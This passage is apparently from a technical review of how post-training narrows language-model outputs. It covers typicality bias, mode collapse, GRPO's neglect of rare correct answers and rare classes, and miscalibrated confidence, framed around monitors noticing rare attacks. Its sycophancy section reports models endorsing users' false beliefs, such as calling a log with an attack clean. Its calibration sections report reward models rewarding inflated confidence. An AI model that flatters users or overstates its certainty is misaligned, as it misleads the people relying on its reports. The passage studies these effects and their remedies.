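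They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B Base measured typicality and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 Base did, both ±0.07. Some of this preference may be good judgment, since typical text can also be clearer, and answers with the same correctness rating may still differ in small errors.

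Putting the biased reward into the KL-regularised solution raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are equal, the power is 2, and two equally useful answers with reference probabilities of 90% and 10% end up at about 99% and 1%. A larger α or a smaller β brings the less typical answer's probability even closer to zero.

A report that mentions something odd is nearly always less typical than one that doesn't, so typicality bias favours the ordinary report when raters think the two are equally useful. When raters can see that the odd finding matters, r_true can outweigh the bias. I therefore expect the bias to do most harm to findings whose importance isn't obvious to the rater, such as a harmless-looking login at a strange hour.

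*Verbalized Sampling* offers a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that on prompts where every option should be equally likely, more than 94% of calls produced the same option, although the models could describe the right distribution. For some prompts the gap in raw scores exceeded 14, or odds of over a million to one. Rewording the question can overcome a gap that large, even though no temperature setting that providers allow can. In these cases, tuning has made the alternatives much less likely without erasing them.

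### Agreement with the user

Annotators may also reward an answer for agreeing with the user. If a log records an attack, but the user writes that it looks clean and asks for confirmation, the agreeable answer leaves out the attack. The tendency to go along with a user's false belief is called sycophancy.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when preference tuning increases sycophancy. At the KL-regularised optimum, sycophancy on a prompt rises if the average of exp(r/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones, and falls if it is lower, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Because the exponential gives high rewards extra weight, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy.

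Suppose the model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time before tuning, every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correcting one, and β = 0.1. Tuning then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the model agrees 65% of the time. If it had started at 1%, it would end up at about 7%, so the same tuning adds fewer errors when the model already rejects the claim almost every time.

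Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong guess. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored all 128. The answers that endorsed the mistake got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

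They then sampled N answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Larger values of N produced more sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less on the others, so the model became more truthful on most prompts. Over the full set, though, a model tuned with RLHF was more sycophantic than its predecessor, which had only had supervised fine-tuning.

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive, but do not test, the penalty that stops sycophancy from rising while changing the tuned policy as little as possible. It equals β log(m₁/m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the made-up case it is exactly 0.2, the size of the unwanted bonus. Using this penalty requires detecting agreement during training and knowing when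 the user is wrong. It is hard to know that the user is wrong about an anomaly that nobody has noticed yet.

Sycophancy is a fault in what the model reports. These experiments don't show whether a model that agrees with the user's mistake has also failed to detect it. Reward models can have other biases of this kind, including one towards confident answers.

### How much variety tuned models lose

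Together, these pressures cause mode collapse, in which the model concentrates on a few typical answers when many would do. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, saved at different stages of training, to find out when the variety disappears. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think models learn to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

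| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no preference labels, caused most of the diversity loss in both models. DPO then removed over a third of the Instruct model's remaining diversity, but very little of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, because Think had learned from the outputs of just two other models and Instruct from a broader mix. The comparison isn't clean, since Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity on average.

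Part of the lost diversity is a loss of wrong answers, which is not a problem. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and Think 93%. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again among correct answers only. The share of the drop that remained was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% on maths, 38% on one coding benchmark and less than 10% on another.

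GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself leads to collapse. In the KL-regularised solution, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so with a penalty weight of β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If two answers earn the same reward and the reference model gives one 99 times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β, so weakening the penalty doesn't help the rarer answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* goes further and traces collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, with or without a weak penalty.

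As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good answers equally likely in the optimal policy. The method increased diversity in language models and in a model that designs molecules, with no loss of quality. But it relies on the reward to identify good answers, so it would not help a correct but unusual finding that the reward model scores poorly.

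These arguments describe where optimisation would end up. The Olmo measurements show that a model can lose most of its variety before reaching that point, by imitating a narrow set of examples.

### Models with too much variety

Collapse isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared four small instruction-tuned models with human answers to social surveys and human solutions to programming problems. The study measured how likely two answers to the same prompt were to match, or how similar they were, and divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than the human answers, and a ratio below 1 means they vary more.

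On the surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On the programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people do. Supervised fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and moved them towards 1 on the programming problems, whether they had started above or below it. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that fits the human answers closely enough must give answers about as varied as people's.

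That is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning always narrows a model. It is less informative about preference tuning, which aims for high reward rather than a match to the human distribution. The measure also barely changes when rare answers disappear. If people split 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% over three answers, and a model drops the third and splits 70–30 over the others, the ratio is 1.001.

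Rare answers can also be hard to recover because valid but unlikely tokens are mixed in with invalid ones far down a model's ranking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found this in 14 models, using another model to judge whether each possible next token could lead to a valid answer. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, so it brings in nonsense along with the rare valid answers. In signal detection terms, lowering the threshold increases recall but adds many false alarms. Larger models did only slightly better.

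### Training for self-consistency

Variation among a model's answers can be useful evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model calls a faint attack suspicious in 30% of its answers and a harmless event suspicious in 5%. With 15 independent answers per alert, a majority vote catches the attack only 5% of the time. An alarm that goes off when at least three answers are "suspicious" catches it 87% of the time and goes off for fewer than 4% of harmless events.

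Self-consistency training rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In this example it would push both the 30% and the 5% towards zero, and the three-answer alarm would stop working. But where the majority is usually right, the training should make single answers more reliable.

Which case applies depends on the task. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K, accuracy rose by 24% for the base model but only 0.4% for Think, whose answers were already nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, majority voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often the misconception. These results are for voting alone, but training a model on the votes would presumably build in the same gains and errors. Rare signals resemble the TruthfulQA questions in that the usual answer is wrong.

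### Narrow outputs and discrimination between inputs

Diversity studies compare several answers to the same prompt, whereas sensitivity concerns how answers differ between prompts. A model that always writes "no threat found" for harmless logs and "possible intrusion" for attacks has no diversity by the first measure, but it discriminates perfectly. Another model could word every report differently without ever distinguishing an attack from a backup job.

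The closest thing to a joint test is *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), which studied values instead of anomalies. The researchers trained models to choose one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism, using everyday dilemmas with one reasonable answer for each side. They used supervised fine-tuning on three models, DPO on one of them and RLHF on another.

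The models soon chose the trained side by default, including on topics left out of the training. With more training, they also became worse at recognising the opposing view. Given a description of that view and two answers, they could no longer reliably pick the answer that expressed it. So narrowing and poorer discrimination can occur together. However, the training was deliberately extreme, with one side preferred on every question in most runs. The recognition test also used the same two-option format, so a model that had learned to always pick the individualist option would fail it.

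Dierking and colleagues then took Llama-3.1 models whose recognition had fallen close to zero and fine-tuned them briefly on recognition questions alone. Recognition rose above 90% on questions they had not trained on, while the models mostly kept their one-sided default. The same model could therefore give a narrow range of answers and still tell the two views apart, so a narrow range alone is not evidence of poorer discrimination. Testing whether preference tuning makes a model worse at noticing anomalies requires giving it normal and anomalous inputs before and after tuning and comparing how well it separates them.

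## Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and rare classes

Annotators may mark an answer down for being unusual, but a program that checks only correctness gives a right answer the same reward however rarely the model produces it. This kind of training can still neglect rare answers and rare examples, because the model learns only from the answers it samples and the examples in its training batches.

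### How GRPO works

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it, including for at least one model that triages security alerts. For each prompt, GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of N answers, often eight.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward R minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant ε to avoid dividing by zero):

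   A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (sd(R) + ε)

4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. A cap limits the effect of any one update, and some versions add a KL penalty like the one in preference tuning.

If one answer in eight is right, the right answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one has about −0.4. If six are right, each right answer has an advantage of only about 0.6. So training strongly reinforces a rare success if it appears in the group. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

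### Rare correct answers

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and 2% of its answers use an unusual but correct method. The chance that no answer in a group of eight uses that method is 0.98^8, or about 85%.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group misses the rare answer and still changes the model. If μ is the chance that an answer is right and τ is the chance that it is right in the rare way, the probability is

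(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance of missing the rare answer. The other two remove the groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, since these cause no update. In the example, this gives:

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 48% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 128 | 8% |

Very small groups of sampled answers often cause no update, and very large ones usually include the rare answer. At sizes in between, training mostly reinforces the common correct answers. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the rare answer tends to become less likely, even as the model gets the problem right more often.

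Researchers look for this effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 measures coverage, meaning how many problems the model can solve at all if it gets plenty of attempts. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on maths problems and tested it on six maths benchmarks and three others (science questions, logic puzzles and following instructions). The scores are percentages:

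| Model | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@256 | Other tasks, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 61.7 |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

With groups of eight, accuracy on maths more than tripled, but coverage fell by 6 points on maths and 15 on the other tasks. Coverage on maths rose with groups of two, so the loss is not inevitable. Plyusov and colleagues also tracked a fixed set of correct solutions that the base model had rarely produced. Training made these solutions less likely at every group size, most of all at eight.

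Their fix, F-GRPO, gives less weight to easy prompts by multiplying every advantage in a group by (1 − the share of right answers)^γ. With γ = 0.5, a group with six right answers out of eight loses half its weight, while a group with one right answer loses only 6%. This brought coverage back to the base model's level on maths but not on the other tasks.

Part of F-GRPO's benefit came from smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues used ordinary GRPO with a learning rate lowered to match, coverage on maths rose to 69.2%, a gain of five of the six points that F-GRPO recovered. On the other tasks, the lower learning rate recovered only two of seven points, so the change in weighting probably mattered more there.

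### How the loss builds up

A reward for correctness is the same whether a model always gives one right answer or spreads its responses over ten right answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows how GRPO then favours a few of the right answers. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 20% and another has 2%. In groups of eight sampled responses, the first appears 1.6 times on average and the second 0.16 times. Each appearance gets the same advantage, so the first answer is reinforced ten times as much. This widens the gap, so the second answer appears even less often in later groups. Once its probability is far below 1/N, where N is the group size, it hardly ever appears and has little chance of recovering.

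Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with three correct outputs. Even when all three started equally likely, chance differences between samples grew until one output dominated. Each output in the toy model has its own adjustable score, but a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so training on one problem may revive a method that has become rare on another.

Their remedy adds a penalty for spreading probability unevenly over the correct answers, which in practice moves some of the reinforcement from the common correct answers in a group to the rarer ones. Across three models and five maths benchmarks, it raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points compared with GRPO. Accuracy fell by 2 points in the smallest model and barely changed in the other two. Some of the benchmarks are very small, and the largest gain, 13 points on the AIME 2024 competition, amounts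 to four problems out of 30. The main comparison is with GRPO rather than the base models, so it doesn't show how much of their original coverage the models kept.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that REINFORCE, the simpler method on which GRPO builds, can make the best answer extremely unlikely while the average reward keeps rising. This can happen even if every update uses exact probabilities instead of samples, so missed samples are not the only cause.

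A made-up case shows how this can happen. The best answer earns a reward of 1 and has probability 1/6, a slightly worse one earns 0.9 and has probability 1/2, and thousands of worthless answers share the remaining 1/3. An exact update reinforces the second answer so much more strongly that the best one loses probability, and larger groups would not prevent this.

Huang and colleagues prove that a KL penalty tied to the base model doesn't prevent the collapse either. A penalty weak enough to let the model improve also lets the best answer lose probability. They recommend a strong penalty that keeps the model close to a recent version of itself, which is updated regularly. Their guarantees for this remedy cover simplified models whose pretrained features stay fixed.

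It is less clear how often coverage falls. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model with DAPO, a GRPO variant. Pass@256 fell from 51.2% to 48.3% at 1.7 billion parameters and rose from 63.3% to 64.2% at 4 billion. The test had 120 questions, so the fall is three or four questions and the rise is about one. Each result comes from a single trained checkpoint.

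The result for the larger model is also hard to interpret because a limit on answer length cut off 21.6% of the base model's answers but only 1.2% of the trained model's. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved more problems, and training might then have appeared to reduce coverage.

### From rare answers to rare classes

Coverage is only loosely related to noticing. A detector that chose between "attack" and "harmless" by tossing a coin would have a pass@256 of almost 100%. And a model that loses one of several ways to reach the right verdict may still reach it by another. But Plyusov and colleagues found that coverage can fall even in mazes with only one accepted solution each, which means the model can no longer solve some of them.

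Studies of rare classes, such as uncommon plant diseases, are more relevant. In these studies the input is rare, and GRPO can fail to learn from it in a different way. If a class makes up 1% of the training images and each update uses eight images, about 92% of updates contain no example of it. When an example appears, the model may get it wrong in all eight answers and learn nothing from it. Meanwhile, updates from the common classes may make the model more likely to give common labels, even to images that don't fit them.

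Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agri-R1*, report the largest losses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to identify crops and their diseases from photographs, and tested it on 3,963 samples. The GRPO version recognised diseases better overall than a version trained by supervised fine-tuning (72.5% against 58.8%). But for four diseases that each made up less than 2% of the training data, recognition fell by more than 20%.

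Rare crops varied widely:

| Crop | Share of training data | Fine-tuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 29.48% | 90.94% | 97.69% |
| Cherry | 1.37% | 91.30% | 31.88% |
| Grape | 1.28% | 90.84% | 100.00% |
| Strawberry | 1.18% | 90.72% | 86.54% |

The cherry figures correspond to 63 and then 22 right answers out of 69, so the drop is probably far too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to competition between classes, since apple appears over 21 times as often as cherry and the two plants are related. Strawberry is in the same family and grape is not, which fits this explanation. But three rare crops are too few to establish it, and they did not test it by changing the class frequencies.

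The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. The fine-tuned version learned from 1.05 million samples and the GRPO version from about 200,000 with the same mix of classes, so the GRPO version had about a fifth as many cherry examples. The GRPO version also learned to write out its reasoning, unlike the fine-tuned version.

### Readmissions to hospital

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict from discharge summaries whether patients would return to hospital. They used 8,000 summaries for training and 1,000 for testing, all from MIMIC, a collection of medical records. About 22% of the patients were readmitted, so the class is a minority but not truly rare.

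Their method, balanced dynamic GRPO, draws a fixed quota of examples from each class and discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. Such groups are common. On another of their datasets, which involves predicting whether a conference will accept a paper, only 21.9% of groups contained both right and wrong answers when reinforcement learning began.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the class quotas but kept the filter, the model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients. Even if all those predictions had been right, it would have caught only about 27% of readmissions. Its macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives each class equal weight, fell from 0.620 before reinforcement learning to 0.586. With the quotas, it rose to 0.652 instead. Since the quotas were the only difference between the two training runs, the unbalanced batches probably caused the model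 to predict so few readmissions.

The collapse may be a good strategy under this reward. A model rewarded equally for every right answer should predict readmission only when its estimated chance is above 50%. Discharge summaries seem to be weak evidence, so few patients may reach that level. Removing the quotas did no harm on a set of legal contracts (macro-F1 was 0.857 without quotas and 0.851 with them). The smallest class there was only 11% of the data, but the model was much more accurate than on the discharge summaries. So the harm seems to depend on how hard a class is to recognise as well as how common it is.

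This looks like a stricter criterion for predicting readmission. Macro-F1 can't confirm that sensitivity stayed the same, because it depends on the threshold too.

### Rare species and pests

The most direct evidence on rare classes comes from *TARS*, in which Park, Kim and Ro (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on four image collections, then continued training from the same checkpoint with different versions of GRPO. This isolates the effect of reinforcement learning far better than *Agri-R1* does. Rare classes had fewer than 20 training images each, or fewer than five in the bird collection. The table gives accuracy percentages for these classes, except for pests, where it gives F1 scores. Results for each GRPO method are averages over three runs.

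| Collection | Training images | Fine-tuned | Plain GRPO | GRPO with balanced sampling | TARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrels | 4,996 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 52.4 | 48.4 |
| Damselflies | 4,042 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Birds | 2,945 | 65.8 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| Pests | 15,178 | 23.8 | 23.5 | 31.2 | 27.7 |

Plain GRPO barely changed scores on the rare classes, while overall scores rose on three collections and stayed level on the fourth. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other kinds of fine-tuning, designed to help with rare or difficult examples. Plain GRPO lowered the rare-class score in 13 of the 16 combinations, mostly by less than 2.5 points, and raised it in the other three.

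The fall was larger in a newer 8-billion-parameter model, from 52.4% to 45.2% on rare squirrels. However, these scores are consistent with a test set that has only 42 images of rare species, in which case the model got three fewer images right.

For pests, Park and colleagues also report precision and recall. In one combination, plain GRPO lowered rare-class recall from 27.1% to 25.0% and precision from 39.4% to 27.1%. A stricter criterion would normally raise precision, so the model probably became worse at telling these pests apart. But in another combination both measures rose, recall by almost 10 points, so GRPO evidently doesn't have a consistent effect on sensitivity to rare classes.

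### What the repairs imply

Balanced sampling picks a class at random and then an image from that class, so rare classes appear as often as common ones. TARS keeps the original sampling but increases the advantages for classes that are both rare and poorly recognised. Each class gets a score of

(average class size / size of this class × error rate)^γ

where the error rate is that of the fine-tuned model. TARS divides the score by the median across classes and multiplies the advantages by the result whenever it is above 1. Suppose the median class is of average size and has an error rate of 40%. With γ = 0.75, a class one-tenth that size with an error rate of 60% would get about 7.6 times the usual weight.

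Balanced sampling helped the rare classes most in all four collections, but TARS scored better overall each time. Concentrating on difficult examples regardless of class size was less reliable, beating plain GRPO on rare classes in two collections and doing worse in the other two. F-GRPO's down-weighting of easy groups might therefore do little for a rare class that is no harder for the model than the common ones.

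These fixes keep the same model, images and reward, and change only how much each class contributes to training. Their success suggests that much of the loss comes from how GRPO distributes updates across classes, and that reinforcement learning can improve recognition of rare classes. The size of the gains doesn't show how much harm GRPO did, though, because extra training would probably help a rare class even if GRPO had never undertrained it.

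Reweighting also has an effect only when the model gives both right and wrong answers to an image. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, and multiplying it by 7.6 changes nothing. On the squirrel collection, 59% of rare-class cases produced both right and wrong answers at the start of training, so TARS had nothing to amplify in the other 41%. Balanced sampling and TARS also require class labels, so developers can use them to give extra weight to a known type of attack, but not to one that nobody has labelled.

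## Calibration after post-training

For kinds of attack that nobody has labelled, people often fall back on checking the cases where the model is least confident. This helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, so the effect of post-training on confidence matters.

Researchers measure a model's confidence in two main ways. Token probability is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. Stated confidence is the number or phrase it writes when asked how sure it is.

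### Base models and tuned models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known result. GPT-4 answered part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and OpenAI measured its confidence in each option as the probability it gave to that option's letter. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards, or from under one percentage point to about seven.

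Newer open models follow the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured ECE on MMLU for six pairs of base and tuned models. They tested each tuned model both with a plain prompt and with its chat format, which separates the user's messages from the model's.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
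|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, so the models became both more accurate and more overconfident.

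The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models for their confidence. Moving the answer into the user's message improved calibration, but lowering confidence in every answer would do that even if the models got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

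Multiple-choice tests are a narrow case because the whole answer is one letter. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined written answers to factual questions, using models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2 families. On trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, the tuned models were again worse calibrated than their base models in all three families.

The researchers then used the base model to score the tuned model's answers:

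1. The tuned model answers a question.
2. The base model receives the question and that answer as text.
3. For each token of the answer, the base model gives a probability, based on the question and the tokens before it.
4. The average of these probabilities is the confidence score.

If the answer were two tokens long and the base model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the score would be their average, 0.7. The tuned model's answer stays the same, and only the confidence changes. Scoring answers this way cut average ECE from 0.37 to 0.16 across five datasets and three models. Not every score became trustworthy, since ECE for Llama's answers to questions from the SQuAD dataset fell from 0.53 but was still 0.30.

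Running a second model takes extra compute, so Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the tuned model's final internal states to the base model's. Confidence scores computed from the mapped states had an average ECE of 0.19, nearly as good as using the base model. The tuned models therefore still contained most of the information needed to reconstruct the better-calibrated scores.

Post-training can worsen the calibration of a model's token probabilities while improving the calibration of its stated confidence. For Olmo 2 on TriviaQA, the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities rose from 0.16 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.20 after DPO and 0.21 after reinforcement learning, while the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.30 to 0.23 and then 0.21. Whether post-training harms calibration can therefore depend on which kind of confidence is measured.

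### Why tuning inflates confidence

Reward models are one cause. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a dataset that marks one answer in each pair as better. They added a line to the answers stating a confidence score on a scale of 0 to 10, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

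When two copies of the same answer differed only in their stated confidence, the reward models usually scored the more confident copy higher, for good and bad answers alike. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one, the models ranked the worse answer higher much more often than they had without the confidence scores. A language model trained on such rewards can get higher rewards by stating high confidence whether or not its answer is good.

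The effect on trained models is less clear. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF. They conclude that PPO raised ECE and lowered AUROC (here, the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one), but their figures are more mixed. When Llama3-8B answered directly, PPO lowered ECE on four of six datasets and lowered AUROC on five. When it reasoned first, PPO lowered ECE on five datasets and raised AUROC on five. When Mistral-7B answered directly, PPO raised ECE on five datasets, but by less than 0.02 each time.

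ECE can also fall without a model's confidence becoming more informative. On an object-counting task with reasoning, PPO raised Llama's accuracy from 54% to 63%, and ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.37. But AUROC was 0.51 before and 0.50 after, so stated confidence was practically unrelated to correctness both times. ECE almost equaled the error rate before and after PPO, as happens when a model claims near-certainty about everything, and it fell only because the model got more answers right.

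Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. PPO-M retrains the reward model to give good answers a higher score when they state high confidence and bad answers a higher score when they state low confidence. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer with its confidence statement removed, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is 2. At 90% stated confidence, an answer that scores 1 above average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 below average loses 0.8.

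When Llama answered directly, PPO-M and PPO-C improved the overall level of confidence more reliably than the ranking of answers by confidence. Both methods gave lower ECE than ordinary PPO on all six datasets, but AUROC improved on only three with PPO-M and four with PPO-C. On SciQ, a set of science questions, PPO-M cut ECE from 0.07 to 0.03, while AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace overconfidence in token probabilities to another cause, preference collapse, in which the tuned model favours the preferred answer by more than people do. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is right. Their full method, which fine-tunes the models again on questions and answers from the relevant subject, reduced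 expected calibration error (ECE) from 14–20% to 2–7%.

### Scale and ranking

If tuning only exaggerates probabilities, a developer can undo the exaggeration. In the earlier example of preference tuning with β = 0.1, a 60–40 split among annotators became odds of about 58 to 1. Dividing the logits by 10 restores the 60–40 split. Temperature scaling does this for a real model, dividing its logits by a single constant, the temperature, which is fitted to a set of answers that people have marked right or wrong.

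Tan and colleagues included temperature scaling as a comparison. The table gives results on TriviaQA.

| Tuned model | ECE, own confidence | ECE, rescaled | ECE, base model's score | Brier, rescaled | Brier, base model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.185 | 0.179 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.194 | 0.195 |

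Rescaling by one constant can't identify which of a model's answers are wrong, so most of Llama's error on this dataset must have come from the scale of its confidence scores. The Brier scores support this, because they penalise poor ranking as well as poor calibration, and after rescaling, the tuned model's Brier score was about as good as the base model's. If tuning had badly damaged the ranking, the base model should have scored clearly better.

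Tan and colleagues also found that answers scoring above any fixed threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 were more accurate when scored by their linear map than by the model's own confidence. This isn't evidence that the map ranks answers better, because lowering all the scores leaves fewer answers above each threshold, and those that remain are more likely to be right.

A temperature fitted in one setting may not suit another. Llama's ECE was 0.09 higher on average when the researchers used a temperature fitted on a different dataset than when they used one fitted on the dataset being tested. They attribute this to differences in accuracy between datasets. Anyone monitoring for rare attacks would face a similar problem, because labelled attacks are scarce and test sets often contain a far higher proportion of attacks than live traffic does.

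Better calibration also doesn't by itself make confidence scores better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) recalibrated token probabilities using how often two answers to the same question agreed. Across 36 combinations of models and datasets, average ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.07, while AUROC went from 0.66 to 0.65. Sampling 100 answers per question and using the rate of agreement as the confidence score raised AUROC to 0.84. A single answer's token probabilities therefore lack much of the information about the model's errors that repeated sampling can provide.

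Some post-training does damage the ranking. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as a worked solution. That information justifies the copy's confidence, but the student learns to express the same confidence even though it won't have the information when people use it.

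On a test of using software tools, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence rose from 0.971 to 0.996, while its expected calibration error barely changed, from 0.324 to 0.321. The chance that a right answer got strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09. In most of the remaining pairs, the two answers were presumably tied at or near maximum confidence.

This measure counts ties as zero, whereas AUROC counts each as half, so it makes saturation look worse than AUROC would. But even if every remaining pair were a tie, AUROC would be at most 0.54, a near-chance result that ECE did not reveal.

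Strict ranking improved in two of the three other combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tested with this method, and worsened in one. They also found a remedy, which was to replace the copy's confidence during training with the student's actual success rate over several attempts at the same problem. On the tool test, this raised the strict ranking measure to 0.56 and slightly improved accuracy.

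### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence c after its answer and gives it the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

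If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (c − p)²

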